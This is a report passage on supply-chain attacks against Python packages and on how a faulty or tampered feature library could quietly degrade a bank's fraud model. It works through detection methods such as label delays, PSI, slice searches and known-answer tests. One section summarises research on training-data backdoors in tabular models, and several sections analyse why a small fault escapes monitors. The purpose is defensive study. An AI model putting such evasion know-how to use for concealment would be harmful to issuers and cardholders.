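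All of these releases searched for passwords, cloud access keys and the tokens that programs use to identify themselves to other services, then sent what they found to the attacker. Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* notes that the elementary-data release also looked for passwords to data warehouses, the large databases in which companies store their business records. The agent-framework release also requested new tokens from cloud services, although StepSecurity could not confirm that it received any.

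Infosecurity Magazine reports that the March version of LiteLLM also tried to spread to connected machines and to install a backdoor that would remain after the theft. The October version regularly checked a file on GitHub for an address from which to download and run more code. The file was empty when Socket looked at it on the day of the attack.

The published accounts describe theft and attempts to spread, but none reports that the malicious code altered a prediction, a feature or any other computed result. The malicious versions of agent-framework still loaded Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked as usual while the theft ran in the background. A thief has good reason to leave the results alone, because strange output may lead a user to look for the cause and find the malware.

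These incidents are good evidence that attackers can get code into widely used Python packages, including some that machine-learning teams install, but not that anyone has used that access to change a model's output.

### Malicious code that changed a result

In at least one large attack, malicious packages changed a value and left the program running. In September 2025, someone took over the account of a developer who maintained popular packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. These included chalk and debug, which a huge number of other programs use. The attacker published versions that watched for cryptocurrency payments in a user's web browser and replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's.

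The replacement address was valid, so a format check would not have caught it, just as one would not catch a recent-payment count of one when the true count is five. But the npm attacker could take the money directly, without knowing anything about the website that had installed the package. An attacker who lowers a fraud score receives nothing until someone makes a fraudulent payment that the lower score helps get approved.

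No compromised library is publicly known to have degraded a fraud model. This is only limited evidence that it has never happened, because such a fault would be hard to notice and a bank that found one would have little reason to publish it. Equifax had outside customers to notify, but a bank whose own fraud model went wrong might not need to tell anyone. Many companies install the same public packages, so one of them would probably have reported a widespread attack by now. An attack on a single company could more easily have stayed secret.

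### Backdoors that come from training data

Researchers have built backdoors into models for tabular data, the kind of data that fraud models use. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, and then it returns the answer the attacker wants. The model has learned this response to the pattern, so the backdoor isn't a piece of hidden code.

In most of these experiments, the researchers altered the training data. For a fraud model, that would mean adding payments with an unusual combination of values and labelling them as genuine, so the model learns to treat the combination as safe. The attacker would have to influence the company's records or labels, which is different from taking over a package on PyPI. High success rates in these experiments therefore do not show how easily an attacker could achieve the same effect through a library.

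The two routes can overlap when training and scoring share code, because a compromised library can then alter the features used to train the next model. The attacker would still control only what the library computes, not the labels, which would come from investigators and cardholders.

### Reaching a fraud team's software

A deliberate attack on a fraud model through its feature library would succeed only if the malicious release reached the scoring service, its code changed a feature that matters to the score, and someone could profit from the change.

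The 2026 incidents are strong evidence for the first of these. Within eight months, attackers published malicious versions of packages belonging to a start-up, an academic community and Microsoft. One victim had strengthened its defences after an earlier attack.

Whether a malicious release reaches a company depends on when the company installs the library. If a fraud team always uses the newest version and rebuilds its scoring service once a day at a random time, a malicious release available for 2 hours 32 minutes has about an 11% chance of being installed, since 152 minutes is 11% of a day. For a release available for 11 hours 25 minutes, the chance is 48%. If the team rebuilds only once a week, the chances fall to 1.5% and 6.8%.

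A lockfile reduces the risk considerably, because a team's builds keep installing agent-framework 1.26.0 as long as its lockfile specifies that version. Among teams with lockfiles, only those that updated them while a malicious version was available would have been unprotected, although IT-Administrator argues that lockfiles would not have protected users in this case. The updated lockfile would record the malicious file's hash, and later builds would install the same file again, at least from any internal store that had kept a copy.

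PyPI also recommends a delay before installing new releases. With a three-day delay, an installer would have skipped every release in the table whose time on PyPI is known, because each was available for less than half a day. Some automated update tools ignore the delay for security fixes, which companies usually want quickly.

### Changing a feature once inside

Malicious code could almost certainly change a feature. The pandas faults accidentally altered results for only some inputs and without raising an error, so someone who controls a library's code could do the same on purpose.

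Any package in the scoring environment is a possible source of the fault, not only the feature library. In several of the 2026 incidents, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, whether or not the program used the compromised package. Python does not isolate packages within a program from one another, so code from a logging tool can in principle interfere with a calculation elsewhere in the program.

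Measures that prevent theft may not protect the scores. Help Net Security quotes Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, who advises companies to use credentials that expire within an hour and to block unapproved outside connections. A malicious package then has little to steal and nowhere to send it. These are good precautions, but a package can miscount recent payments without a password or an outside connection.

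A compromise could also change scores by accident. The attacker who published agent-framework 1.26.1 altered the file that sets up the package, then restored Microsoft's original in the next version. An attacker making such changes in a hurry could easily disturb a feature, and the victim might then discover a theft because its fraud scores had changed.

### Who would profit, and what they would need to know

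The obvious beneficiary is a group that already makes fraudulent payments. In the invented example, the faulty library lets through an extra 24 fraudulent payments a day. If these averaged €120, they would be worth €2,880 a day, or about €60,000 over three weeks. One group would receive all of that only if it made every one of the extra payments. It would also need a supply of stolen cards and a way to turn the purchases into money.

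Stealing credentials pays sooner and takes less preparation than altering fraud scores. After the October attack on LiteLLM, the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing cloud keys about four and a half hours after stealing them. The same malware works on every company that installs the package, whereas a change to a fraud feature affects only companies whose models use that feature. An attacker who controls a popular package for two hours therefore has a strong reason to choose theft, as all the attackers in these 2026 incidents did.

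This argument is weaker for an attacker targeting one particular company. An organised group might find a large bank worth months of work, and it could steal more than €60,000 by sending more payments through the gap. But more fraud also produces more complaints from cardholders, which makes the gap easier to notice.

The attacker would also have to know a great deal about the target. A public library's code shows how it counts payments, but not which banks use it or when they update it. Without the model, an outsider could not tell how much a wrong count would change a score, if at all. Many of the most useful features come from the target's own code, and an attacker would have to guess what they are.

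An attacker could get some of this knowledge from earlier thefts. In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen through the March attack on LiteLLM and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. Credentials from such a theft can open a company's code repositories, which may hold its feature definitions and list of dependencies. An employee could already know the same things.

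However, anyone with that much access usually has easier options. Someone who can change the bank's repositories could alter a rule directly, and a thief with access to its data could sell the card numbers. Tampering with an outside library makes sense mainly for someone who knows how the model works but cannot change the bank's systems. That is a small group, which might include former employees and suppliers.

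### Would anyone remove the release in time?

PyPI and the maintainers removed most of these malicious releases within hours. This suggests that an attacker would have too little time to profit from a changed score, because getting fraudulent payments approved requires the code to keep running for days or weeks, while a thief needs it to run only once.

But removing a release from PyPI does not remove it from machines that have already installed it. A scoring service built during those two hours keeps using the malicious file until somebody rebuilds it. After a credential theft, public warnings include advice to rebuild, so the fault would normally last until a company acted on that advice.

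The speed of removal also depended on what the code did. The reasons listed in the OSV entry for classifying elementary-data as malicious include concealed code and several kinds of data theft. A feature library has no reason to read passwords, so a scanner can treat that behavior as suspicious without understanding the library. A change to how the library counts payments is much harder to classify, because maintainers often change such calculations for good reasons.

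Accidental faults give a rough idea of how long a wrong result can last when nothing else looks suspicious. LiteLLM's caching bug lasted six days even though it doubled or tripled some customers' spending, and Equifax used faulty features for about three weeks. Both faults lasted far longer than the malicious releases with known removal times, but two cases are too few for an estimate, and neither involved a public feature library.

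Comparing a published release with its source code could expose tampering in the release regardless of what the code does, even if the only change was to a sum. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 of its earlier PyPI releases with their source code and found that all of them matched. This check would not expose a change that a hostile maintainer made in the source code itself.

### How likely the threat is

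Companies that install public packages should expect one of their dependencies to have a malicious release sooner or later, and code in such a release could clearly change a fraud feature. However, there is no evidence that anyone has used a malicious release this way to get payments past a fraud model, and the attackers seen so far had simpler ways to make money.

A deliberate attack of this kind therefore looks unlikely for any one company in a given year, though nobody has the data to estimate the probability reliably. It is most plausible at a large institution that uses a public library for an important feature, updates that library automatically and has already had internal code or documents stolen. An honest mistake in a library is much more likely than an attack to change a company's fraud scores.

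## Why the overall detection rate shows the fault late

In the invented example, the issuer misses 24 more fraudulent payments a day after the rebuild, whether the fault in library L is a mistake or an attack. But the overall detection rate, the figure its managers are most likely to watch, falls only from 80% to 78.8%.

The fault will probably go unnoticed for weeks, for four reasons. First, the affected slice contains little of the issuer's fraud, so it barely changes the overall detection rate. Second, fraud labels arrive late. Third, some frauds are never labelled, and the system's own decisions affect which ones are. Fourth, fraud changes all the time, so a small fall in the rate could have an innocent explanation. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and the third sometimes helps the issuer.

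### A small slice barely moves the total

The slice's detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, a drop of 60 percentage points. But the slice holds only 40 of the 2,000 daily frauds, or 2%, so the overall rate falls by 1.2 points. Even if the system missed every fraud in the slice, the overall rate would fall by just 1.6 points.

How much the overall detection rate dilutes the fault depends on the slice's share of fraud, which can differ a lot from its share of payments. This slice holds 0.5% of payments but 2% of fraud, because fraud is four times as common there as elsewhere. If the slice had the average fraud rate, it would contain 10 frauds a day, and the same fault would lower the overall rate by 0.3 points.

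A fall of 1.2 points in one day could easily be due to chance. Suppose the system catches each fraud with 80% probability, independently of the others. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a measured rate, is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. The fall is 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone produces a fall at least that large on about one day in eleven.

Seven fully labelled days contain 14,000 frauds. With that many, the standard error drops to 0.34 points, and the fall in the detection rate is about 3.5 standard errors. An issuer that raises an alarm when the rate falls by three standard errors would have roughly a 70% chance of catching the fault in the first full week of labels. Random variation alone would trigger that alarm about once in 740 checks.

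However, frauds are not independent. A gang may use the same method on 50 cards, and the system may catch nearly all of those payments or almost none. Suppose the true detection rate varies by 1.5 points from day to day for such reasons. The standard error of a weekly average is then 0.66 points, and the fall is only 1.8 standard errors. The issuer would need 20 labelled days to reach three standard errors, and even more if bad days tend to cluster, because averaging then removes less of the variation.

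| What the issuer measures | Fall (points) | Standard error (points) | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud, one day | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All fraud, seven days | 1.2 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| All fraud, seven days, true rate varies by 1.5 points a day | 1.2 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| The slice alone, one day | 60 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The last row shows how much clearer the fault is in the slice than in the total. One labelled day in the slice has 40 frauds, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points, so a fall of 60 points is far too large to be chance. Even if the slice's true rate varied by 10 points a day, the fall would still be about five standard errors.

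The 1.5-point figure is an assumption, and an issuer can replace it with one from its own history. If the issuer's overall detection rate is very steady, it will show the fault after about a week of complete labels.

### How long labels take

A week's transactions take much longer than a week to be fully labelled. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the card being blocked in a working card-fraud system. It was under an hour for 1% of the defrauded cards and under a day for 30%. For most cards it was no more than a week to ten days.

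If labels take ten days to mature and the issuer pools a week of them, it first has the full week's labels on day 17. By then it has missed 17 × 24 = 408 extra frauds, worth about €49,000 at the €120 each assumed earlier. If day-to-day variation means it needs 20 days of labels, the alarm comes around day 30, after 720 extra missed frauds.

Ten days may be too short a wait for labels on the frauds this fault hides. When a faulty feature keeps a fraudulent payment from the investigators, the issuer has to wait for the cardholder to complain, which takes longer. The fault makes more labels depend on complaints, so the wait will be longer than it was in the past.

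*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard (2025), gives a longer delay of one to six months, citing a 2022 article rather than its own measurements. This range includes investigations, disputes and chargebacks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured only until the card was blocked. With a one-month delay, the weekly alarm would come around day 37, after 888 extra missed frauds.

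*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) tracks reports of fraud at 30, 60, 90 and 120 days for payments made in April and May 2026, using labels recorded by October. Its percentages exclude any fraud reported later, so the measured delays are shorter than the true ones.

Reporting delays also differ between kinds of payment. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant payments, bases its delays on statistics from the country's central bank. It draws 35% of reports from a fast group with a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest from a slow group with a median of five days. These figures are simulator settings rather than direct measurements, and they leave out fraud that nobody reports. But they show that an average delay can be misleading, because many reports arrive within minutes while others take days.

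Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, as Tax and colleagues point out, so labels from this source eventually stop arriving. An issuer can be confident that it has all of a period's chargebacks only after the deadline has passed for the last payment in that period.

After an alarm, there is a further delay while banks carefully test and approve software changes before deploying them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this deployment delay and the label delay together can put six months or more between first suspecting a problem and confirming it with labels.

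### Which frauds get a label

Nobody knows the detection rate exactly, because the total number of frauds includes missed ones that nobody reported.

Suppose investigators confirm every flagged fraud, but cardholders report only half of the missed ones. Before the rebuild, the issuer knows of 1,600 flagged and 200 missed frauds, so it measures a detection rate of 88.9%. After the rebuild, it knows of 1,576 flagged and 212 missed frauds, so it measures 88.1%. The measured fall is about 0.75 points, while the true fall is 1.2. Over seven labelled days, the measured fall is 2.7 standard errors, which is below the alarm level even if the true rate is otherwise steady.

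Measuring the detection rate early makes the fault even harder to see. After three days, investigators might have confirmed all the flagged frauds while cardholders have reported only a tenth of the missed ones. The measured rate would then be 97.6% before the fault and 97.4% after it. A dashboard that includes last week's payments without waiting for their labels will therefore show a high detection rate that barely changes when the fault occurs.

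In the extreme case, no cardholder in the slice reports anything, so the slice's measured detection rate is 100% both before and after the rebuild. Its confirmed frauds fall from 32 to 8 a day, and the issuer might conclude that the thieves have moved elsewhere.

Missing labels can hide much fraud for a long time. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a detection method that flagged 385 online platform users with no fraud label. About 15 months later, the researchers checked 20 of them at random. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. Because the sample was small, up to about one in seven of the 385 could still have been innocent. Even so, anyone who treated the unlabeled users as innocent would have badly underestimated the method.

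Selective labels help the issuer in one respect, because the frauds that get through are the ones that can produce complaints. If cardholders report half of the missed frauds, complaints from the slice rise from 4 to 16 a day, while complaints across the whole issuer rise only from 200 to 212. Anyone who counts complaints by slice can easily notice the increase, even if the overall detection rate hardly changes.

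### Correcting for missing labels

An issuer that blocks payments can get less biased labels from a control group, a random share of payments that it always approves. Tax and colleagues describe this as a common practice in online commerce, although it lets some fraud through. A control group of 1% would contain only about 20 frauds a day, so the detection rate measured over a week would have a standard error of 3.4 points, nearly three times the fall the issuer is looking for.

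Random checks of unflagged payments would also be slow to show the fault. Only about 400 of the issuer's million daily payments are missed frauds, so 1,000 checks a day, ten times Worldline's daily alerts, would find only one every two or three days. If the issuer made 500 random checks a day within the slice, it would find about three missed frauds a day after the rebuild and fewer than one before it, but it would have to know which slice to check.

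*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes a statistical correction that costs less. The method first calibrates the model's fraud probabilities against past labels, because raw scores can be too high or too low. Until a payment's label arrives, the method counts the payment according to its calibrated probability, so a payment with a probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a fraud. When the label arrives, the method replaces this value with 0 or 1.

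In Prati and de Faria's experiments on artificial and real data, the correction recovered the detection rate in some real settings but only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of flagged payments that are really fraudulent. They explain that the correction fails if frauds get their labels sooner than genuine payments, because the labels that have arrived then contain too much fraud and skew the calibration. This often happens with card fraud. Amekoe and colleagues note that labels for fraudulent payments arrive quickly, while most genuine payments count as genuine only after a fixed period.

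A faulty feature causes a more basic problem, because it changes the score that the correction relies on. Suppose the 24 newly missed frauds each have a score of 0.04, like the card in the worked example. Until their labels arrive, the method counts them as 24 × 0.04, or about one fraud. Recalibration would not help quickly, because it uses older labels, most of them from before the rebuild. The method is useful when labels are slow but the model and its inputs are sound.

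### Innocent explanations for a small fall

Once the overall rate has visibly fallen, someone still has to decide whether to investigate, because customers' behaviour changes from day to day even without a fault. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measure these changes for payments in physical shops by training a classifier to tell one day's payments from another's. The better the classifier does, the more the two days differ.

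Tax and colleagues say that fraud systems experience drift almost constantly, partly because thieves change their methods until something works. They add that improving one model can cause drift in another. If a web shop improves the model that checks customers at login, it stops some thieves before they reach the payment page. The mix of fraud that reaches the payment model then changes, and that model's detection rate can change although nobody has modified it.

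A small change in the mix of fraud can look the same as the fault in L. Suppose the system catches half of a difficult kind of fraud, which makes up 10% of the issuer's total, and 83.3% of the rest. The overall rate is 80%. If the difficult kind grows to 13.6% of fraud, the overall rate falls to 78.8%, the same as after the rebuild. That is 272 difficult frauds a day instead of 200, an increase one active gang could produce.

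The timing of a drop in the detection rate offers a clue to its cause. According to Tax and colleagues, thieves tend to shift gradually towards methods that work, whereas a software change takes effect at once, so a faulty library would lower the rate in a single step on the day of the rebuild. To see the step, the issuer has to plot frauds by payment date, because plotting by label date spreads it over days or weeks. Even then, daily variation would hide a 1.2-point step in the overall rate, though a 60-point step in the slice would be obvious.

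However, companies often try a software change on some of their users first, so a fault may reach more payments gradually as the new version spreads. The detection rate would then change gradually rather than in a single step, and the fault would look more like a change in criminal behaviour.

### Predicting the model's errors

Sethi and colleagues tried to avoid the wait for labels by training a second model to predict the fraud model's mistakes. In their system, PRODEM, the second model uses the same features as the fraud model and estimates the probability that the fraud model is wrong about each payment. PRODEM adds up these estimates to track the fraud model's performance.

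They tested it using nine months of data from a large card issuer, with over 3 million payments a month. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the error-predicting model on the third, then used the remaining six months for testing. A second test used about 5 million card accounts a month instead of individual payments.

In both tests, PRODEM detected a decline in the fourth month of the test period. The older methods detected it in the fifth or sixth month. An extra month's warning is valuable if labels take up to six months, although two declines are too few to show how reliable the advantage is.

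PRODEM's estimates were less accurate than its timing. In the payment test, the share of fraud caught, measured by value, fell by 55.6% between the first and last months, but PRODEM estimated a fall of 34.1%. In the account test, the true fall was 32.4% and the estimate was 51.3%. It tracked false alarms better, estimating increases of 170% and 144% when the true figures were 201% and 173%. The published formula for the share of fraud caught also divides by the value of all actual fraud, which a user would have to estimate because it isn't known until the labels arrive.

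These declines were much larger than the one in the invented example. PRODEM typically raises an alert when the estimated share of fraud caught falls below 75% of its normal level. The fault in L lowers the overall rate only to 98.5% of normal (78.8 / 80), so even a perfect estimate would not trigger the alert.

The second model also reads the wrong feature, so both models treat an undercounted card as ordinary. PRODEM could learn to recognise such errors only if its training data included labelled examples of them. It is better suited to a gradual, widespread decline than to a new fault in a small slice.

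### Splitting the detection rate by slice

If one day of labels in the slice reveals so much, an obvious remedy is to show the detection rate separately for each country, payment type and so on. This works well when one group contains most of the affected payments, even if that group is much larger than the slice. Suppose the slice has 40 frauds a day, all in a region that has 200 a day. The region's detection rate falls by 12 points, which is over four standard errors in a single day.

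But few people would think to put the time-zone offset on a dashboard before they had seen this fault, and splitting by the wrong attribute can make the fault harder to see. Suppose the dashboard splits the detection rate by 20 types of merchant, each with 100 frauds a day, and the slice's frauds are spread evenly among them. Each type has two frauds from the slice, so its rate falls by 1.2 points, the same as the overall rate. But each type's rate has a standard error of 4 points, larger than that of the overall rate, so the fall is harder to see in any one type than in the total.

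Very narrow slices can also have periods with no fraud, which leaves the detection rate undefined. Prati and de Faria calculate the chance of this. In a slice of 250 payments a day with a fraud rate of 0.8%, it would happen on about 13% of days. It happens more often when frauds come in bursts. In one of their simulations, 57.6% of the periods contained no case of a rare class, while the formula for independent arrivals gave less than 1%.

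### Searching for the slice automatically

A computer can check far more slices than a person can. With 12 attributes of ten values each, there are 6,600 slices defined by two attributes and 220,000 defined by three. However, some healthy slices will look bad by chance. If the issuer tests 10,000 healthy slices with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect about 500 false alarms.

A stricter threshold solves this for a large fault. The issuer can keep the risk of any false alarm across all 10,000 slices at 5% by flagging only falls of more than about 4.4 standard errors. The affected slice fell by 9.5 standard errors, well above that threshold. But a slice with only four frauds a day cannot reach it on one day's labels. The probability of missing all four by chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so this would happen in about 16 of 10,000 such slices on any given day.

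*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that avoids testing thousands of slices. SHIFT takes data from two settings, such as before and after a software change, and splits them into two parts. It uses the first part to find the group whose results seem to have worsened most, and the second to test whether the decline is real. Because the second part played no role in choosing the group, a chance decline in the first part does not bias the test. If the test finds a decline, SHIFT then looks for a few input variables that could explain it.

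One experiment with SHIFT found a feature fault. The researchers trained a model at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions, then applied it at another hospital that serves a different population. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in one group of patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as the likely explanation. The researchers checked and found that the two hospitals extracted this feature differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant decline due to changes in the inputs.

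This is good evidence that a search by slice can lead investigators to a faulty feature that nobody suspected. But the group contained 41.8% of the second hospital's data. In the main simulations, Singh and colleagues set a minimum group size of 5%, and SHIFT detected one kind of change 94% of the time and another 56%. The slice in the invented example is 0.5% of payments. Accuracy would also be the wrong measure for this slice, because 24 extra errors among its 5,000 payments lower accuracy by less than half a point. Running SHIFT on fraudulent payments alone would help, since accuracy would then equal the detection rate, but the slice would still be only 2% of those payments.

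*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) instead searches combinations of attributes exhaustively. For each slice, it can measure ROC AUC, which is how often the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It skips any combination that provably cannot rank among the worst slices found so far. On a large census dataset, this cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. SubROC then tests the worst slices on separate data, tightening the significance threshold to allow for the number tested.

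The significance test is important because a search can pick out slices that look bad only by chance. When Siegl and colleagues ran a basic search with the same measure on five datasets and took the five worst slices from each, only one of the 25 passed the test. Most were groups of 20 to 30 cases that looked bad by chance. With the full method, the slices were much larger and far more passed, except on small datasets, where almost none did.

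The researchers also tested SubROC with a planted fault, reversing the model's scores for a group of 54 people, about 0.5% of the data searched. The full method put the group at the top of its list, while the basic search missed it. However, the full method also failed when it used either of two other performance measures. Reversing every score in a group is also an extreme fault, whereas a library that undercounts payments on some cards in a slice would leave many of the slice's scores unchanged.

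SubROC looks for slices where a model does badly, whether or not it used to do better there. Every fraud model has such slices, so an issuer would need to compare the results from before and after the rebuild. The search is also limited to the attributes in its data. If these include the customer's country but not the time-zone offset, it may find Nepal but miss the other places with unusual offsets. Finding Nepal would still give an engineer a useful lead.

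Both methods need labels. If labels take ten days to mature, even a search that identifies the slice from the first day's labels can't do so until day 11, after 264 extra missed frauds.

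## Checks that do not wait for fraud labels

Labels can take weeks to arrive, but the issuer has every feature value and score as soon as it scores a payment. It can watch their distributions, for example by comparing the share of payments with a low count this week and last month. It can also compute the features of the same payment twice, with different versions or different programs, and look for differences.

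Monitoring distributions takes little effort, and many companies already do it. But the fault in L affects so few payments that this check would probably miss it. Comparing two computations could find the fault before the new version goes into service.

### The population stability index

The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved is the population stability index (PSI). It has become something of an industry standard in credit scoring, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. An analyst divides a feature or score into bins and finds each bin's share of payments in an earlier reference period (q) and in the current period (p). The index is

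PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if no bin's share has changed. Teams usually investigate a PSI between 0.1 and 0.2. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives 0.2 as the typical alarm level in financial services and says nobody has established its error rate.

Suppose a feature has ten bins with 10% of payments each, and the new version of L moves 0.5% of all payments from one bin to another. That is the largest move the fault could cause, because the slice holds only 0.5% of payments. One bin falls to 9.5% and adds −0.005 × ln(0.95), or 0.00026, to the PSI. The other rises to 10.5% and adds 0.005 × ln(1.05), or 0.00024. The total is 0.0005, which is 200 to 400 times too low to raise an alarm. About 6.5% of all payments would have to move between the two bins for the PSI to reach 0.1.

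For small changes like this one, the PSI is roughly proportional to the square of the share of payments that move between bins. If the fault changes the count for only 2,000 payments a day, or 0.2% of traffic, the PSI drops to 0.00008. It is zero if the wrong values stay in the same bins as the right ones, which is one reason du Pisanie and colleagues recommend testing the original values as well as the binned ones.

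The issuer could try a much lower alarm level. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses a PSI scaled by sample size to check that online experiments assign users at random. If the two periods contain n and m payments and differ only by chance, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a known distribution. For two days of a million payments each, a PSI of 0.0005 becomes 250. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average of about 9 and exceeds 17 only 5% of the time, so the change is far too large to be due to chance.

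However, this test assumes that customers behave identically on both days. The results in *Evidence Sufficiency* for undisturbed online payments imply feature PSIs of about 0.05 to 0.23 between one month and later ones. A companion paper, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), reports the same figures as below 0.07. The papers disagree, but even a natural change of 0.05 is 100 times the size of the fault's effect. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the fault would probably sound every day. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was statistically significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

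A high PSI does not show what caused it either. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for marketing. Each person then has one more recent enquiry, so a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign rates them all as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The index cannot distinguish this from a real change in who applies.

### Distributions within a slice

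The same fault is easy to see if the analyst looks only at payments with unusual time-zone offsets. Suppose half of these 5,000 payments normally have a count of one, and the fault reduces the count to one for another 2,000. The share with a count of one rises from 50% to 90%. With two bins, "one" and "more than one", the PSI is 0.88, several times the alarm level. The issuer can compute it at the end of the first day.

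This is a stronger signal than the slice's detection rate because it uses all 5,000 payments instead of the 40 frauds. But the issuer again has to choose the right slice. Dashboards usually group payments by business categories such as country and merchant type, but software faults often depend on the format of the input, so it makes sense to also monitor features by time-zone offset, phone prefix and browser version, even if those groups mean little to the business.

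More monitors produce more false alarms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend statistical methods that control the rate of false alarms across many monitors. Better data checks can also help. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, developed one for a large technology company and report that its alarms were 2.1 times as likely to point to real problems as those of an earlier method.

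### Range, missing-value and cross-feature checks

Simpler checks flag impossible or suspicious values. A range check might require the count of recent payments to be a whole number of at least one, since the count includes the current payment. The faulty count of one meets this requirement, so the check would not catch it.

A missing-value check tracks how often a feature is absent. The fault in L passes this check too, because the library always returns a number. But in the variant where L returns "missing" and the issuer's code replaces it with zero, both checks can detect the fault. Zero is below the minimum of one. If 0.1% of counts are normally missing, a failure across the whole slice raises the figure to about 0.6%, which is easy to notice if the missing-value check runs before the replacement.

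*deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper from Amazon, mentions that badly chosen default values and accidental changes in a feature's scale can change predictions unexpectedly. pandas 3.0.0 can cause a scale error that turns an hour into 3.6 seconds. Such an error affects nearly every payment, so tracking the feature's median would expose it.

Cross-feature checks flag impossible combinations of values. For example, a card cannot have more payments in the past hour than in the past 24 hours. If L undercounts only the 24-hour window, it might report five payments in the past hour and one in the past day, which fails the check. If L leaves the same payments out of both windows, both counts are one and the check passes despite the error.

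Another test compares a card's count of recent payments with its recent spending. If the count is one, the spending should equal the amount of that payment. Suppose the thief in the worked example has made five payments of €120. If different code adds up the amounts, the card has a count of one and spending of €600, which cannot both be right. But if L computes the sum from the same incomplete list, it returns €120 and the two features agree, so the check misses the fault. A cross-feature check is therefore most useful when the two features come from different code.

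### An experiment with injected drift

*Evidence Sufficiency*, a preprint by independent researcher Oleg Solozobov, seems at first to show that monitoring without labels works almost perfectly on payment data. It was released before formal peer review and uses the public IEEE-CIS dataset of 590,540 online payments over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then altered copies of the next five 30-day periods in three ways.

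In the first, he simulated covariate drift, a change in the distribution of the features, by adding random noise to three of the 52 monitored features, including the payment amount. In the second, he added noise and changed some fraud labels. In the third, he imitated concept drift by relabelling more and more frauds as genuine while leaving the features unchanged. His monitoring software, which used only the features and the model's output, detected the first two kinds of drift in all five periods but never detected the third.

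The software's unchanged readings in the third result were inevitable, because it had no access to the labels and nothing else had changed. This limit matters when criminals change their methods without changing their feature values, but the fault in L does change feature values, so the software could in principle detect it.

The difficulty is the size of Solozobov's noise, which ranged from 0.3 standard deviations of each feature in the first period to 2.0 in the last, or from 0.2 to 1.5 when he also changed labels. Noise of two standard deviations would make many small payment amounts negative, which a range check would catch immediately. He reports a feature PSI about 13 times the study's cap of 1.0, which is about 26,000 times the PSI that the fault in L produces.

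The study's definition of detection also helped. The software combined its readings with the age and completeness of the labels into a single score between 0 and 1. Drift counted as detected if this score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the added noise. In the first period, the noise lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.65. Both values are in the study's "degraded" band, so an operator who saw only the noisy data would have received no new warning. In his companion paper, Solozobov acknowledges that operators of a live system have no undisturbed copy for comparison.

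If the fault in L raised both the feature PSI and the score PSI by 0.0005, the combined score in the study's formula would fall by about 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the difference that counted as detection. The experiment is reasonable evidence that monitoring detects large changes across all payments, but it gives no reason to expect an alarm when a fault affects 0.5% of them.

Solozobov also simulated periods of 30 to 180 days in which no labels arrive. Even without drift, the combined score fell below 0.5, the study's minimum for adequate evidence, after about 32 days, mainly because the labels were getting older. A low score may therefore mean only that the issuer needs fresh labels.

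When a reference period gets old, alarms can sound even without a fault. In the companion paper, Solozobov applied the method to 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club, an American lending company, using a model trained on loans from 2008. The feature PSI was above 0.5 in every later year, twice the alarm level of 0.25. From 2012 onwards, all four of the study's alarms sounded with or without added noise. Comparing each week with the previous one would avoid this, but a sudden fault would then appear only in the first comparison, because the following week's reference period would already contain it.

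### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses fixed inputs, so changes in customers can't affect its result. The team stores raw inputs with their correct feature values, and software recomputes the features at every change. For library L, one input could be a card with five payments in an hour, all with timestamps in Nepal's time zone (UTC+5:45), and a correct count of five. Version 2.4.8 returns one, so the test fails and the release stops before it affects any customer's score.

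Such a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Useful cases include clock changes, leap days, payments exactly 24 hours apart, duplicate records, and every time-zone offset in use. Engineers should also add an input for each fault they find, so that a later version cannot bring it back unnoticed.

A stored answer can be wrong. Suppose the team creates its test after the rebuild and fills in the answers by running version 2.4.8. The test then stores a count of one for the Nepalese card, so the faulty library passes and the repaired version 2.4.9 fails. The test still shows that something has changed, but an engineer who trusts the stored answer will reject the repair. For important features, someone should work out at least some of the answers by hand from the raw records.

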